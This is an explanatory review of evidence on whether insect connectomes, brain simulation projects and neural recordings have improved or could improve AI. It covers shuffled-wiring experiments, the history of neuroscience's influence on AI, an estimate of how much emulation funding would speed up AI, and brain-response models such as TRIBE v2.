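One task was to add two numbers whose total was at most 100. On problems that were not in the training set, networks with the real wiring averaged 92.8% correct and those with shuffled wiring averaged 67.9%. The worst of the four real-wiring runs (78.8%) beat the best of the eight shuffled runs (72.5%).

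The other task used language, with a vocabulary of 100 words. Simulated events, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another, activated the corresponding sensory neurons in the fly's legs. The network then had to pick the sentence that described the events in the right order. Guessing would score about 17%. Across four ways of placing the input and output neurons, the real wiring averaged 61.6% and the shuffled wiring 44.2%. For one of these placements, Cho and colleagues also tried 20 different shuffles. The real wiring scored 71.4%, and the best shuffle scored 58.9%.

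These are large differences on tasks that have nothing to do with a fly's life, and they are the best evidence so far that a connectome has a generally useful structure. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because the real wiring led by 26 points in the placement the team had used to develop its training settings but by only 12 to 16 points in the other three.

It is also unclear which feature of the wiring helped. In the fly, 30% of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after shuffling. If these two-way connections explain the result, engineers could add them to any network without needing a brain map. Cho and colleagues suggest testing this with shuffles that preserve such features.

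*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the other clear win for a brain's wiring. Jin's team used a fly's brain wiring to control a simulated fly body. They first trained the network to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already make the body walk and fly, then improved it through trial and reward. The table gives the average error in the body's angle, in degrees.

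| Controller | Walking straight | Turning sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Degree-preserving shuffle | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network without fly wiring | 6.8 | 13.9 |

If random wiring had been the only control, the fly's wiring would have looked far more impressive than it does beside the degree-preserving shuffle, because the random wiring did so badly in sharp turns. The comparison with the shuffle was slightly unfair, because the real network's connection strengths were based on synapse counts, while the shuffled connections all had the same strength. But Jin and colleagues report that the real wiring also did better when its connections all had equal strength.

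This experiment had a shuffled control, which the digital sphinx lacked, so it shows that the fly's wiring affected how well the body moved. But that wiring evolved to control walking, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on other tasks. The ordinary network that served as the teacher could also walk before the fly-wired one had learned anything.

### When shuffled wiring does better

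*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) used simulated evolution instead of ordinary training. Each virtual forager had a simplified fly brain, with 512 groups of neurons plus 1,000 cells from the fly's centre for learning about smells. The foragers searched for food, in some worlds with a predator or toxic food, and the most successful ones reproduced with small random changes. After 550 generations, foragers with shuffled wiring scored about 0.2 points higher on fitness than those with the real wiring, with both of the usual shuffling methods. For scale, foragers with the real wiring scored about 2.4 in a later experiment.

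Park traced the gap to direct connections from the smell neurons to the neurons that command movement. In the real wiring, these connections carry only 0.012% of the smell neurons' output, but shuffling raised this to between 10.6% and 10.7%. A direct connection lets a forager turn towards food by reflex, which is a good strategy in a simple world. When Park shuffled only the interior of the brain and preserved the connections leaving the senses and those entering the movement neurons, the average gap shrank to 0.07 or less.

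Two further experiments make this explanation convincing. Adding shortcuts to the real wiring raised its fitness in all ten repetitions, by an average of 0.44. Rewiring the same kinds of connections without creating shortcuts had almost no effect. So even a degree-preserving shuffle can be an unfair comparison, because it keeps each neuron's number of connections but changes how quickly signals get from the senses to the muscles. The shuffles of Cho and colleagues also shortened the routes from the senses to the output, but the real wiring still performed better. Shortcuts may help with reflexes but do little for a task that requires remembering the order of events.

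Long connections had a similar effect in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026). The team attached a realistic model of the fly's eye to its brain wiring, and trained the network to tell colours apart, distinguish circles from stars, and judge which colour had more dots. Every version was nearly perfect at colours. The other two tasks separated the real wiring from four randomised versions:

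| Randomised version | What it keeps from the fly | Accuracy compared with the real wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewiring | Each neuron's number of outgoing connections | Higher |
| Free rewiring, then pruning | Total length of wiring | Higher |
| Shuffling between pairs at similar distances | Total length and the mix of short and long connections | Lower |
| Shuffling synapse counts within each neuron | Which neurons connect to which | Lower |

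Accuracy on circles and stars was 64% with the real wiring and 70% with free rewiring. Signals had only three steps to get from the eye to the output neurons, so long connections helped a lot.

The real wiring was more accurate only than the versions that also preserved the lengths of individual connections, and the team tested just one example of each version. The pruned network had the same total length of wiring as the real network and was more accurate, which doesn't fit Correig-Fraga and colleagues' summary that the real network is more accurate for the same amount of wiring. A more defensible conclusion is that the fly's wiring works well for a brain that must avoid long fibres, as a fly's must because it has to grow and power them. A neural network in software can connect distant neurons as easily as neighbouring ones, so a design that saves fibre may not benefit it.

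The worm's wiring has been tested only in a more limited way, in a study of reservoir computing. This method trains only the output layer and leaves the connections inside the network (the reservoir) fixed. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, built reservoirs from the wiring of 297 worm neurons and measured general abilities, such as how well the network retained past inputs, under 96 combinations of settings. Shuffled versions of the wiring scored higher on average, but the real wiring's scores varied less across settings.

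Neither difference clearly comes from the wiring. Before testing a reservoir, researchers usually multiply all its connection strengths by

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{target}}}{\rho_{\text{raw}}}$$

where $\rho$, the spectral radius, measures how strongly activity feeds back through the network. Shuffling the worm's wiring lowered $\rho_{\text{raw}}$, so this step gave the shuffled networks stronger connections. Churchland and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the wiring from the effect of the stronger connections. They also had to guess whether about half of the connections excite or inhibit.

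### The values that a map leaves out

Modellers have to choose the values that a connectome leaves out, such as how fast synapses change. They often adjust these values until the real wiring works and then use the same ones for the shuffled wiring. Liu, in a study from November, shows that this favours the real wiring even when wiring has no effect at all. Let $S_R$ and $S_N$ be the scores of the real and shuffled wiring under some choice of values, and suppose that neither tends to be higher. If researchers keep only the choices for which the real wiring reaches a threshold $c$, then

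$$\mathbb{E}[S_R - S_N \mid S_R \ge c] \ge 0$$

On average, the real wiring will seem at least as good as random wiring, and usually better. This is like comparing two equally good archers only on days when the first one shot well.

Liu compared real and shuffled wiring in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment. With parameter values tuned for the real wiring, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher on smell memory than the shuffled wiring, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference was the same when Liu tuned each version separately. But when Liu allowed only values consistent with experiments on flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower.

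The result depended almost entirely on what share of the active cells belonged to one particular subtype. Imaging of real flies suggests the share is about 44%, and at around that level the model with the real wiring learned properly in only 1 of 120 attempts. Since real flies learn smells well, the model is most likely missing something. In that case, neither the win nor the loss shows much about the fly's wiring.

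Two other claims passed every version of Liu's test. Learning was better when the dopamine signals for reward and punishment went to separate places, as they do in the fly. The fly's compass circuit also needed its real layout to remember a direction in the dark. The real circuit did so in 42% of 400 combinations of values, and thoroughly rewired versions never did.

Training can apparently make up for the wrong layout, though. *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Yad trained networks to hold a direction, using the real compass wiring and 60 alternatives. The real wiring beat 29 of 30 random networks but only 24 of 30 degree-preserving shuffles, which is too few to rule out luck. Liu had varied only six overall settings, while training of this kind can adjust every neuron separately.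 Wiring may therefore matter less when training can adjust more settings. Cho's result is an important exception, because those networks had 25.6 million adjustable strengths and the real wiring still won easily.

Yad and Nabila also found that the trained compass networks were extremely fragile. Changing every connection strength by 1% raised the typical error from about a degree to between 10 and 28 degrees. Networks trained on one fly's map and moved to another's did no better than chance. Some of the difference between maps comes from how the wiring is measured rather than from the flies themselves. Using different software to detect synapses in the same fly changed the measured wiring almost as much as switching to the most similar other fly.

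### Learning a task and learning it better

In Cho's experiment, a network with the wiring of a fly's brain learned arithmetic, but the shuffled networks learned it too, getting two-thirds of the sums right. A large network with adjustable connection strengths can learn something with almost any wiring, so learning a task shows only that the fly's wiring doesn't prevent learning. Any benefit from copying the fly has to be measured by comparing the real wiring with a good control.

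That gap is large in the experiments by Cho and Jin, and small, uncertain or reversed in most of the others. The studies differ too much in their tasks and training for a count of wins to mean much. Of the positive results, Cho's deserves the most weight because it used a thorough shuffle, many repetitions and tasks far removed from what flies do. Fly wiring probably has some general feature that helps certain networks learn. But nobody has identified that feature, so engineers can't yet tell whether they need the connectome or just a rule for making similar networks.

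Beating a shuffled fly brain is also a low standard for AI. Cho tested only one more conventional design, a fully connected network with about the same number of adjustable strengths. It scored 8.7% on the language task, which is worse than guessing, so the training settings probably did not suit it.

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison. Its network, FlyVision, borrows features of the fly's visual system, such as separate pathways for light and dark, without copying individual connections. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, FlyVision got 66% right. ResNet18, a small vision network based on a 2015 design, got 69%. FlyVision had about a third as many adjustable values but needed four times as much arithmetic for each image. Its smaller size might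 be useful on a device with very little memory, but it is not a large advance in capability.

### From flies to people

These results can't show whether a human connectome would improve AI, because people depend on learning much more than flies do. Cho's networks replaced the fly's connection strengths with new ones learned in training. An equivalent experiment with a human connectome would keep the brain's general layout but erase what the person had learned.

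For the same reason, a poor result for fly wiring is not evidence against emulation, which would copy much more than the wiring. The fragility of the compass networks is more relevant because it suggests that small errors in a brain map could ruin a model unless modellers could correct them afterwards. Real brains presumably make such corrections all the time.

A human version of Cho's experiment would require a complete human connectome, and a network with one adjustable strength per synapse would have over six million times as many strengths as the fly network. Researchers have tried a coarser version, using maps of the connections between whole brain regions as reservoirs. Liu describes a 2026 study by Bertamini and colleagues, which found that between 28% and 75% of the reported advantage of adult human wiring came from which connections were strong rather than which regions were connected.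 The wiring of newborns did have an advantage of its own, but so did an artificial network with mostly local connections and a few long ones, which researchers can generate without scanning a brain.

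## How much has brain science contributed to AI so far?

Brain science gave AI some of its founding ideas, including the artificial neuron and the layered design of the first networks that recognised images well. It has contributed much less to the advances behind today's language models, which came mostly from mathematics, engineering and bigger computers. The large brain simulation projects, one of which received about €600 million, have had hardly any effect on AI.

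Copying a brain's wiring has not yet given AI a new ability, so it matters whether engineers have learned useful principles from the brain in the past.

### The claim and the doubts

The best-known case for brain science is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues. All four authors worked at DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded. They argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for a thinking machine would work, so it makes sense to study the brain, which does. Studying it might suggest a new algorithm. It might also give engineers more confidence in an algorithm they already have, if neuroscientists find that the brain uses something similar.

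Sceptics accept that the brain inspired AI researchers but doubt that they learned much from it. A critical review from 2024 concluded that ideas have flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Its main argument is that researchers can't discover a principle from recordings of neurons unless they know what kind of pattern to look for, and that this knowledge has usually come from other fields. For example, neuroscientists got their theory of efficient coding from communications engineering and some of their models of memory from statistical physics.

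The two sides are closer than they seem, because Hassabis and colleagues concede that AI has rarely copied a complete solution from the brain. Their disagreement is about whether AI researchers would have had the same ideas at about the same time without neuroscience. We can't test this directly, but dates can rule out some influences, since an idea can't have come from a later discovery.

### Artificial neurons and image recognition

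The clearest debt is the artificial neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of very simplified neurons could compute logical functions, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described one that learned from corrections. The version in use today is

$$y = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

An artificial neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a connection strength $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the total through a simple function $\phi$. AI researchers borrowed from neuroscience the idea of many simple units that learn by changing their connections. They left out nearly everything else, including spikes, the shapes of cells and brain chemistry.

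Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are based on more specific findings about the visual cortex. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that certain cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in one small part of the visual field. They later described other cells that respond to a feature anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on these two kinds of cells, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

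But these networks depend on a trick that Hubel and Wiesel's results contradict. A convolutional network applies the same small filter $k$ at every position $p$ in the image:

$$y(p) = \phi\Big(\sum_q k(q)\, x(p+q)\Big)$$

A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels has nine connection strengths. If each of 10,000 positions had its own filter, the network would have to learn 90,000. Sharing one filter makes training far easier, but it assumes that the cells are identical. Hubel and Wiesel's cells had receptive fields (the areas they respond to) of different shapes, ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across.

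The idea of using layers came from the brain, and engineers made it practical by ignoring some of the biology. This is still the best example of AI researchers borrowing the brain's structure, because Fukushima worked directly from the recordings.

### Reward and dopamine

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, came more from psychology than from neuroscience. Psychologists knew that a dog that has learned to expect food after a bell will also learn to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if food never follows the light directly. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain results like this and to build machines that learn.

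Their answer was temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in its general form in 1988. The system keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each situation $s$. After each step it calculates a prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward the system has just received, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If $\delta_t$ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the system raises $V(s_t)$. When the bell follows the light, $V(s_{t+1})$ is already high, so the light gains value without any food.

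The 2024 review points out that Sutton and Barto had already tried to model conditioning in 1981, using largely the same animal data that they explained with the new method in 1990. If the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, Sutton and Barto might have found it in 1981. Instead, they first had to work out the mathematics of learning from delayed rewards. This shows that the data were not sufficient, but they may still have been important, because trying to explain them could have motivated years of work.

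The connection with the brain came later, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the activity of dopamine neurons closely resembles $\delta$. The neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Neuroscience had gained a theory of dopamine from AI. The discovery is also the best example of the reassurance that Hassabis and colleagues have in mind, because it suggested that engineers were using a method good enough to have evolved in the brain as well.

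### Replay and attention

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari video games at an expert level. It stored its past moves and their results and trained on random samples of them. Without this method, called experience replay, it would have learned from long runs of nearly identical frames, which makes training unstable.

Hassabis and colleagues write that a theory of memory directly inspired experience replay. According to the theory, the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them during rest and sleep, which gradually teaches the cortex. But experience replay dates from 1992, and the earliest version of the theory they cite is from 1995. Hassabis was on the DeepMind team and should know what inspired it, so most likely brain research encouraged the team to revive an existing technique. If so, neuroscience influenced the choice of method but not its invention.

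Attention is harder to judge because the word has several meanings. When people look at a scene, they examine a few places in turn and ignore most of the rest. DeepMind researchers imitated this in 2014 with a network that took a series of "glimpses" of an image. In the same year, another group built a translation network that learned which words of the original sentence to use for each word of the translation.

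The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, developed from the translation work. Its attention step is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Each word fragment has a query (in $Q$), a key (in $K$) and some content (in $V$), and $d$ is the length of each key. The network compares every query with every key, then gives each fragment a weighted average of all the fragments' content, with more weight on the better matches. It does this for all the fragments in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips well. Transformer attention shares its name with human visual attention, along with the general idea of giving more weight to what matters. But human attention saves effort by leaving most of a scene unexamined, whereas the transformer's comparisons add work.

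### Backpropagation and scale

Almost all modern AI learns by backpropagation, which comes from calculus. It works out how much the network's final error $E$ would change if each connection strength $w$ changed slightly, then adjusts them all in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Hassabis and colleagues note that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the 1980s were the first to appreciate what this method meant for intelligence. Interest in the brain clearly helped keep neural network research going while most AI researchers were working on logic, but no discovery about the brain led to backpropagation.

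Backpropagation seemed biologically implausible. To adjust a connection, it needs error signals from many layers away, whereas a real synapse changes mainly in response to the two neurons it joins. Neuroscientists have since looked for ways in which the brain might achieve something similar, so in this case AI has given neuroscience a research question. AI has also influenced research on vision. When one group compared more than 30 computer models with activity in the visual areas of humans and monkeys, the evidence favoured deep networks trained to recognise objects.

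Modern language models combine transformers and backpropagation with an enormous amount of text and computing power. Engineers learned how much scale helps by training larger and larger networks and measuring the results. Neuroscience deserves some credit for the early systems that led to these models, but very little for the steps that made them so capable.

### What the simulation projects gave AI

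Most of the ideas AI has borrowed from brain science came from small experiments or theories of learning. Detailed simulation has contributed much less. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005. In *The Blue Brain Project* (2006), he proposed biologically accurate models that would help explain how the brain works and what goes wrong in disease.

The Blue Brain Project ended in 2024 after modelling 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, according to its *Press Resources*. Its main products were software that builds models of mouse brain tissue semi-automatically and a platform where other scientists can experiment on the models. The models represent an average mouse brain, not a particular one. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* lists achievements in neuroscience and computing but no contribution to AI, though it mentions using AI to extract facts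 from the scientific literature.

Markram also led the much larger Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. He said it would simulate a human brain at the level of cells within ten years. Its official goal, as quoted in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, was more modest but included "new brain-like computing technologies". Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes a 2014 protest letter from more than 150 scientists, after which the board replaced Markram's three-person executive committee.

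The project received €607 million and closed in 2023 without simulating a human brain. It produced a detailed brain atlas, personalised models for planning epilepsy surgery (now in a trial with 356 patients) and EBRAINS, an online platform of data and software for neuroscientists.

The Human Brain Project contributed little to AI. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, who reviewed the project for the European Commission in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024), found that the original proposal did not mention AI. Researchers added it later and published some respected work on learning rules that a brain could plausibly use. One of these rules, e-prop, started from an AI idea, adapting the error-reducing approach of ordinary AI to networks of spiking neurons. Pipa and colleagues judged the AI work "quite fragmented", with little direct impact on applications, and noted that few of the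 results had been tested in realistic settings. The most tangible result for computing was support for two existing families of brain-like chips, one of which led to a start-up.

The same assessment's executive summary praises "remarkable advances" in AI, and EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* repeats the praise in its announcement. The chapter on AI deserves more weight because it describes what researchers built and how much progress they made with it.

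The two projects are a reasonable test of whether detailed brain simulation improves AI as a by-product. During the Human Brain Project's ten years, AI went from recognising photographs to holding conversations, and none of the main steps came from the project. Neither project is a fair test of whether brain science in general can help AI, because AI was not their main purpose. Hassabis and colleagues also explicitly distinguish their approach from Blue Brain's, because they want the brain's algorithms without the details of its cells.

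### Spaun, a brain model built to do things

Chris Eliasmith's team in Canada, which published Spaun in 2012, started from the tasks a brain has to perform. Spaun had millions of simulated spiking neurons, far fewer than the 86 billion in the Fudan model, but it could do much more. It looked at images of digits and answered by drawing with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks included counting and copying the style of a handwritten number.

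The team designed most of Spaun's connections mathematically. In their method, a group of neurons represents a quantity $x$ through its firing rates $a_i(x)$, and one can recover the quantity by adding up the rates with suitable weights $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

With different weights, the same neurons can pass on some function of $x$ instead. A designer can therefore choose a calculation and work out connections that make neurons perform it. Spaun shows that one system of brain-like neurons can carry out several kinds of task. But its abilities came largely from algorithms its designers chose, including deep networks from AI, and ordinary software could already do similar things.

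In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), Eliasmith wrote that slow computers were the main obstacle to running models like Spaun. He also doubted that larger standard networks would be enough to produce sophisticated minds. Computers have since become much faster, and standard networks have benefited far more than models like Spaun. Eliasmith was arguably right that AI needed new theory as well as scale, since the transformer was a new design, but that design did not come from modelling the brain.

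### Would emulation research speed up AI?

One 2026 estimate tries to calculate how much earlier advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. Suppose that neuroscience contributes a fraction $F$ of AI progress, that the world spends $S$ a year on the relevant neuroscience, and that advanced AI is $T$ years away. An investment $I$ then makes up $I/(ST)$ of the relevant spending over that time, so it brings AI forward by

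$$F \times \frac{I}{ST} \times T = \frac{F I}{S} \text{ years}$$

The number of years until advanced AI cancels out. To estimate $F$, the author sorted 20 major innovations by how much they owed to neuroscience:

| Influence | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | Artificial neural networks, convolutional networks |
| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning, experience replay, attention |
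| None | 13 | Backpropagation, transformers, scaling laws, learning from human feedback |

The author reads this as a contribution of about 20% over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the past five. As a further check, computation-related neuroscience gets $2 billion to $4 billion a year, around 2% of the $100 billion to $200 billion spent on AI research. The author settles on an average of 3% for $F$, while thinking that the single most likely value is zero. If $100 million is about 7% of annual spending on the relevant neuroscience, the gain is

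$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

The estimate's full range is 0.2 to 4 days.

The table depends heavily on personal judgement. It lists no influence from neuroscience on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a network's units, but Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout to the randomness of real neurons. They also see links to brain or cognitive research in three other entries from the bottom row: backpropagation, a type of memory network and the representation of words as lists of numbers. If a strong influence counts as 1 and a weak one as a half, neuroscience gets 22.5% of the credit in the original table, or 32.5% if those four entries move up to "weak". Weighting the innovations by importance could raise or lower this share, because the artificial neuron and the transformer both matter more than most of the others. The decline in neuroscience's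 influence is more convincing than any of the percentages, since the table has no strong influence after 1989.

AI companies' spending on neuroscience is a poor guide to its value, because they can read the papers for free and have little reason to fund the research even if it helps them. The author argues that short-sightedness could explain the low spending only if the companies' mistake were implausibly large, but letting governments pay for research that companies can use for free isn't a mistake. The estimate also uses inconsistent figures for the size of the field, $2 billion to $4 billion a year in one step and $1 billion to $2 billion in the next. Using $3 billion in both reduces the gain to less than half a day.

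A bigger problem is that progress may depend on one large discovery. The author allows for a 20% chance per decade of a finding that moves AI forward by five years, and considers this generous. At $1.5 billion a year, $100 million would pay for 1/150 of a decade's relevant research, so it would have about a 1 in 750 chance of funding the discovery. The average gain is two and a half days, but that figure is misleading because it describes a small chance of gaining five years. Emulation research might also be better or worse than other neuroscience at making such discoveries. And a discovery can't save five years if AI would have reached the same ability in three without it.

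Even if the original figure is ten times too low, $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a week on average, which is a good reason to doubt that a project of this size would noticeably speed up AI. The estimate is a much weaker guide to the effect of a programme costing tens of billions of dollars, which would be larger than the rest of the field and might change how neuroscience works.

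### What brains still do better

Brain science could still produce a discovery useful to AI, despite its weak recent record. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues listed several human abilities that AI lacked, including learning from a few examples, applying knowledge in unfamiliar situations, planning, and learning new skills without losing old ones. In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues called for more investment in "NeuroAI", especially in studying how animals move and interact with the physical world. They proposed testing whether artificial animals can match the skills of real ones.

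AI has since closed some of these gaps without much help from brain science. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that the hardest challenge might be an AI that plans at several levels, is truly creative and solves problems that people can't. By late 2026, AI agents can plan and complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. These advances came mainly from larger language models, reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem.

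Progress on learning from few examples is more mixed. One test from the 2017 list was to recognise a new handwritten character after seeing it once. Large models can now pick up many new tasks from a handful of examples, but only after training on trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million by the early teens. People are therefore still much better at learning a language from scratch, though some of their advantage may come from what evolution built into the brain.

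Continual learning remains a weakness of artificial neural networks. When a network trains on a new task, it tends to overwrite the connection strengths it needed for an old one. Most language models avoid the problem by keeping their connections fixed after release and storing new information in notes or long prompts. This works well for facts, but it is not the same as gradually getting better at a job.

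The brain has already suggested one solution. Experiments on mice found that some synapses become harder to change after learning, which protects old skills. DeepMind researchers used this idea in a 2017 method called elastic weight consolidation. When the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2$$

The first term is the error on the new task. The second penalizes moving each connection $w_i$ away from its old value $w_{A,i}$, and the penalty is larger for connections with a high importance $F_i$ for task A. A larger constant $\lambda$ protects the old skills more strongly. This is a clear recent case of AI borrowing from brain science, but it has not become a standard way to train large language models. Better knowledge of plasticity might lead to a more useful method, though a frozen emulation would have the same weakness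 as the language models.

Animals probably keep their clearest lead over machines in movement. Robots have improved a lot, but it is still hard for them to match the combination of speed, balance and recovery from mistakes that a squirrel shows when crossing unfamiliar branches. Research on small brains could help, but engineers are also improving robots with simulation and larger training sets, so a method based on findings from a fly would have to beat methods that are already getting better.

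The brain also uses impressively little energy, about 40 watt-hours for two hours of work. Eight H100 chips use that much in around 26 seconds, but they can serve many users in that time, so the difference per task is much smaller. A more efficient design would make AI cheaper and let companies run more of it. It would be a leap in capability only if the savings made possible something that nobody could otherwise afford.

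*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) gives a different reason to keep studying the brain. If AI stopped improving once computing clusters cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, developers would need new ideas, and some might have to come from the brain. Koene favours studying whole brains because intelligence may depend on how different regions work together, which research on one region at a time could miss. He expected to know within a few years whether scaling would stall. Two and a half years later, scaling has not stalled, so brain research looks less necessary as a hedge than it did, but it could still help if AI stops improving before it can learn continually or move as well as an animal.

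## Can recordings of brain activity improve AI without a full simulation?

Recordings of brain activity have improved a few small AI models, but engineers could get similar gains more cheaply without them. So far, AI has helped brain research more than the recordings have helped AI. For example, a network trained on enough recordings can predict fairly well how a mouse's or a person's brain will respond to a new film.

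This route is attractive because it avoids the hardest parts of emulation, and researchers can collect the data from healthy volunteers.

### How a functional digital twin works

To build a functional digital twin, researchers record a brain while its owner watches films, listens to stories or performs a task. They then train a network to turn each stimulus $s$ into the activity that it produced:

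$$\hat{y}_v(t) = f_v(s;\, \theta), \qquad \text{choosing } \theta \text{ to minimise } \sum_{v,t} \big(y_v(t) - \hat{y}_v(t)\big)^2$$

Here $y_v(t)$ is the measured activity of neuron or brain region $v$, $\hat{y}_v(t)$ is the prediction, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable values. Researchers judge the network on stimuli they left out of training. They usually measure its performance by the correlation $r$ between predicted and measured activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

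The parameters $\theta$ of a functional twin need not correspond to synapses, so the twin may reach the right answer by a completely different route from the brain's. In Shiu's fly model, each connection strength comes from a count of real synapses, so deleting a connection in the model gives a prediction about real flies. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a functional twin is a simulation, and it usually covers only how part of a brain responds over a few seconds.

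In a review covered by the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human*, Ruohan Zhang's team uses "digital twin" more strictly, to mean a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Most of the models below would not meet this definition.

### A piece of mouse cortex and a whole young fish

The best-known digital twin models part of the mouse visual cortex. Andreas Tolias's team at Stanford, with collaborators elsewhere, published it in April 2025. They trained it on about 15 hours of recordings from eight mice watching clips from action films. Stanford Medicine reported that it could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and to still images. Still images are a harder test because the twin was trained only on video.

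The team also applied the model to data from MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with electron microscopes. According to The Debrief, the data covered more than 70,000 neurons, and the model's training had included no anatomy. The model's description of how each neuron responds still predicted a good deal about the neuron's type and location, which the researchers could check against the microscope images. This is encouraging for emulation because it suggests a close link between what neurons do and how they are built, but emulators need to predict activity from structure, which is the reverse of what was done here.

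The mouse twin models vision but can't make decisions or learn. Stanford University's *The Enigma Project* describes Tolias's follow-up, which trains networks with about a billion adjustable values on neural activity, images and the animal's behaviour together.

ZAPBench, a benchmark that Google and its partners released in 2025, sets a different problem. It uses about two hours of recordings from the young zebrafish whose brain Harvard, Janelia and Google also scanned with an electron microscope. A model receives a short stretch of activity and has to forecast every neuron for roughly the next 30 seconds. The score is the average size of the error:

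$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big|\hat{x}_i(t) - x_i(t)\big|$$

The better models beat simple guesses such as each neuron's recent average, but their forecasts get less accurate further into the future. Google researchers later did better by forecasting the three-dimensional video of the brain without first reducing it to one signal per neuron. Once the fish's connectome is ready, researchers can test whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts. A clear improvement would be good evidence that recordings of activity alone miss something important.

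### Predicting human brain scans

Most of the human data come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. The most prominent model trained on these data is Meta's TRIBE v2. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people. The main training used only 452 of those hours, from 25 people who each spent a long time in the scanner. The researchers used the rest to test the model on people it had no data about.

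TRIBE v2 contains three existing AI models, one each for text, sound and video. They turn a film into lists of numbers, and another network learns to use these to predict activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain. On the best test data, the correlation between its predictions and the group's average response was nearly 0.4. That accounts for about 16% of the variation ($0.4^2$), but some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. The typical participant's own scan matched the group average only half as well as the model's predictions did. The model also reproduced some classic experiments. For example, when given pictures of faces, it predicted activity in the region that responds to faces in real brains.

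Newer models do better on narrower tasks. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) used scans of six people watching the sitcom *Friends* to train a model about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2. It predicted the average responses of 324 new people listening to stories better than TRIBE v2 did. The comparison somewhat favoured the smaller model, because it specialises in speech and TRIBE v2 had no pictures to work with. But the result casts doubt on whether bigger models and more scans are all the field needs, especially as adding other groups' recordings did not consistently improve Moussa and Toneva's results.

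### Good predictions without the right mechanism

The human visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. The auditory cortex has a similar map for pitch. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 with the flickering wedges and rising tones that neuroscientists use to chart these maps, and found neither map in the model. Preferred pitch varied by only 0.14 octaves across the model's auditory cortex, compared with 2 octaves in a control model with a built-in map.

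TRIBE v2 did get motion right. Of the 1% of points that responded most to motion, 22% fell in the correct area, which covers 0.42% of the cortex. Strawa had predicted the failure on visual position because the model averages its video features over the whole image, which discards information about where things are. The missing pitch map is harder to explain.

So a model can score well while lacking one of the best-established features of the brain it imitates. In The Transmitter, Mariya Toneva warns that hidden correlations can mislead researchers studying brain areas they don't yet understand. For example, long words take longer to say, so a model that receives only text could predict some activity in the auditory cortex without representing sound.

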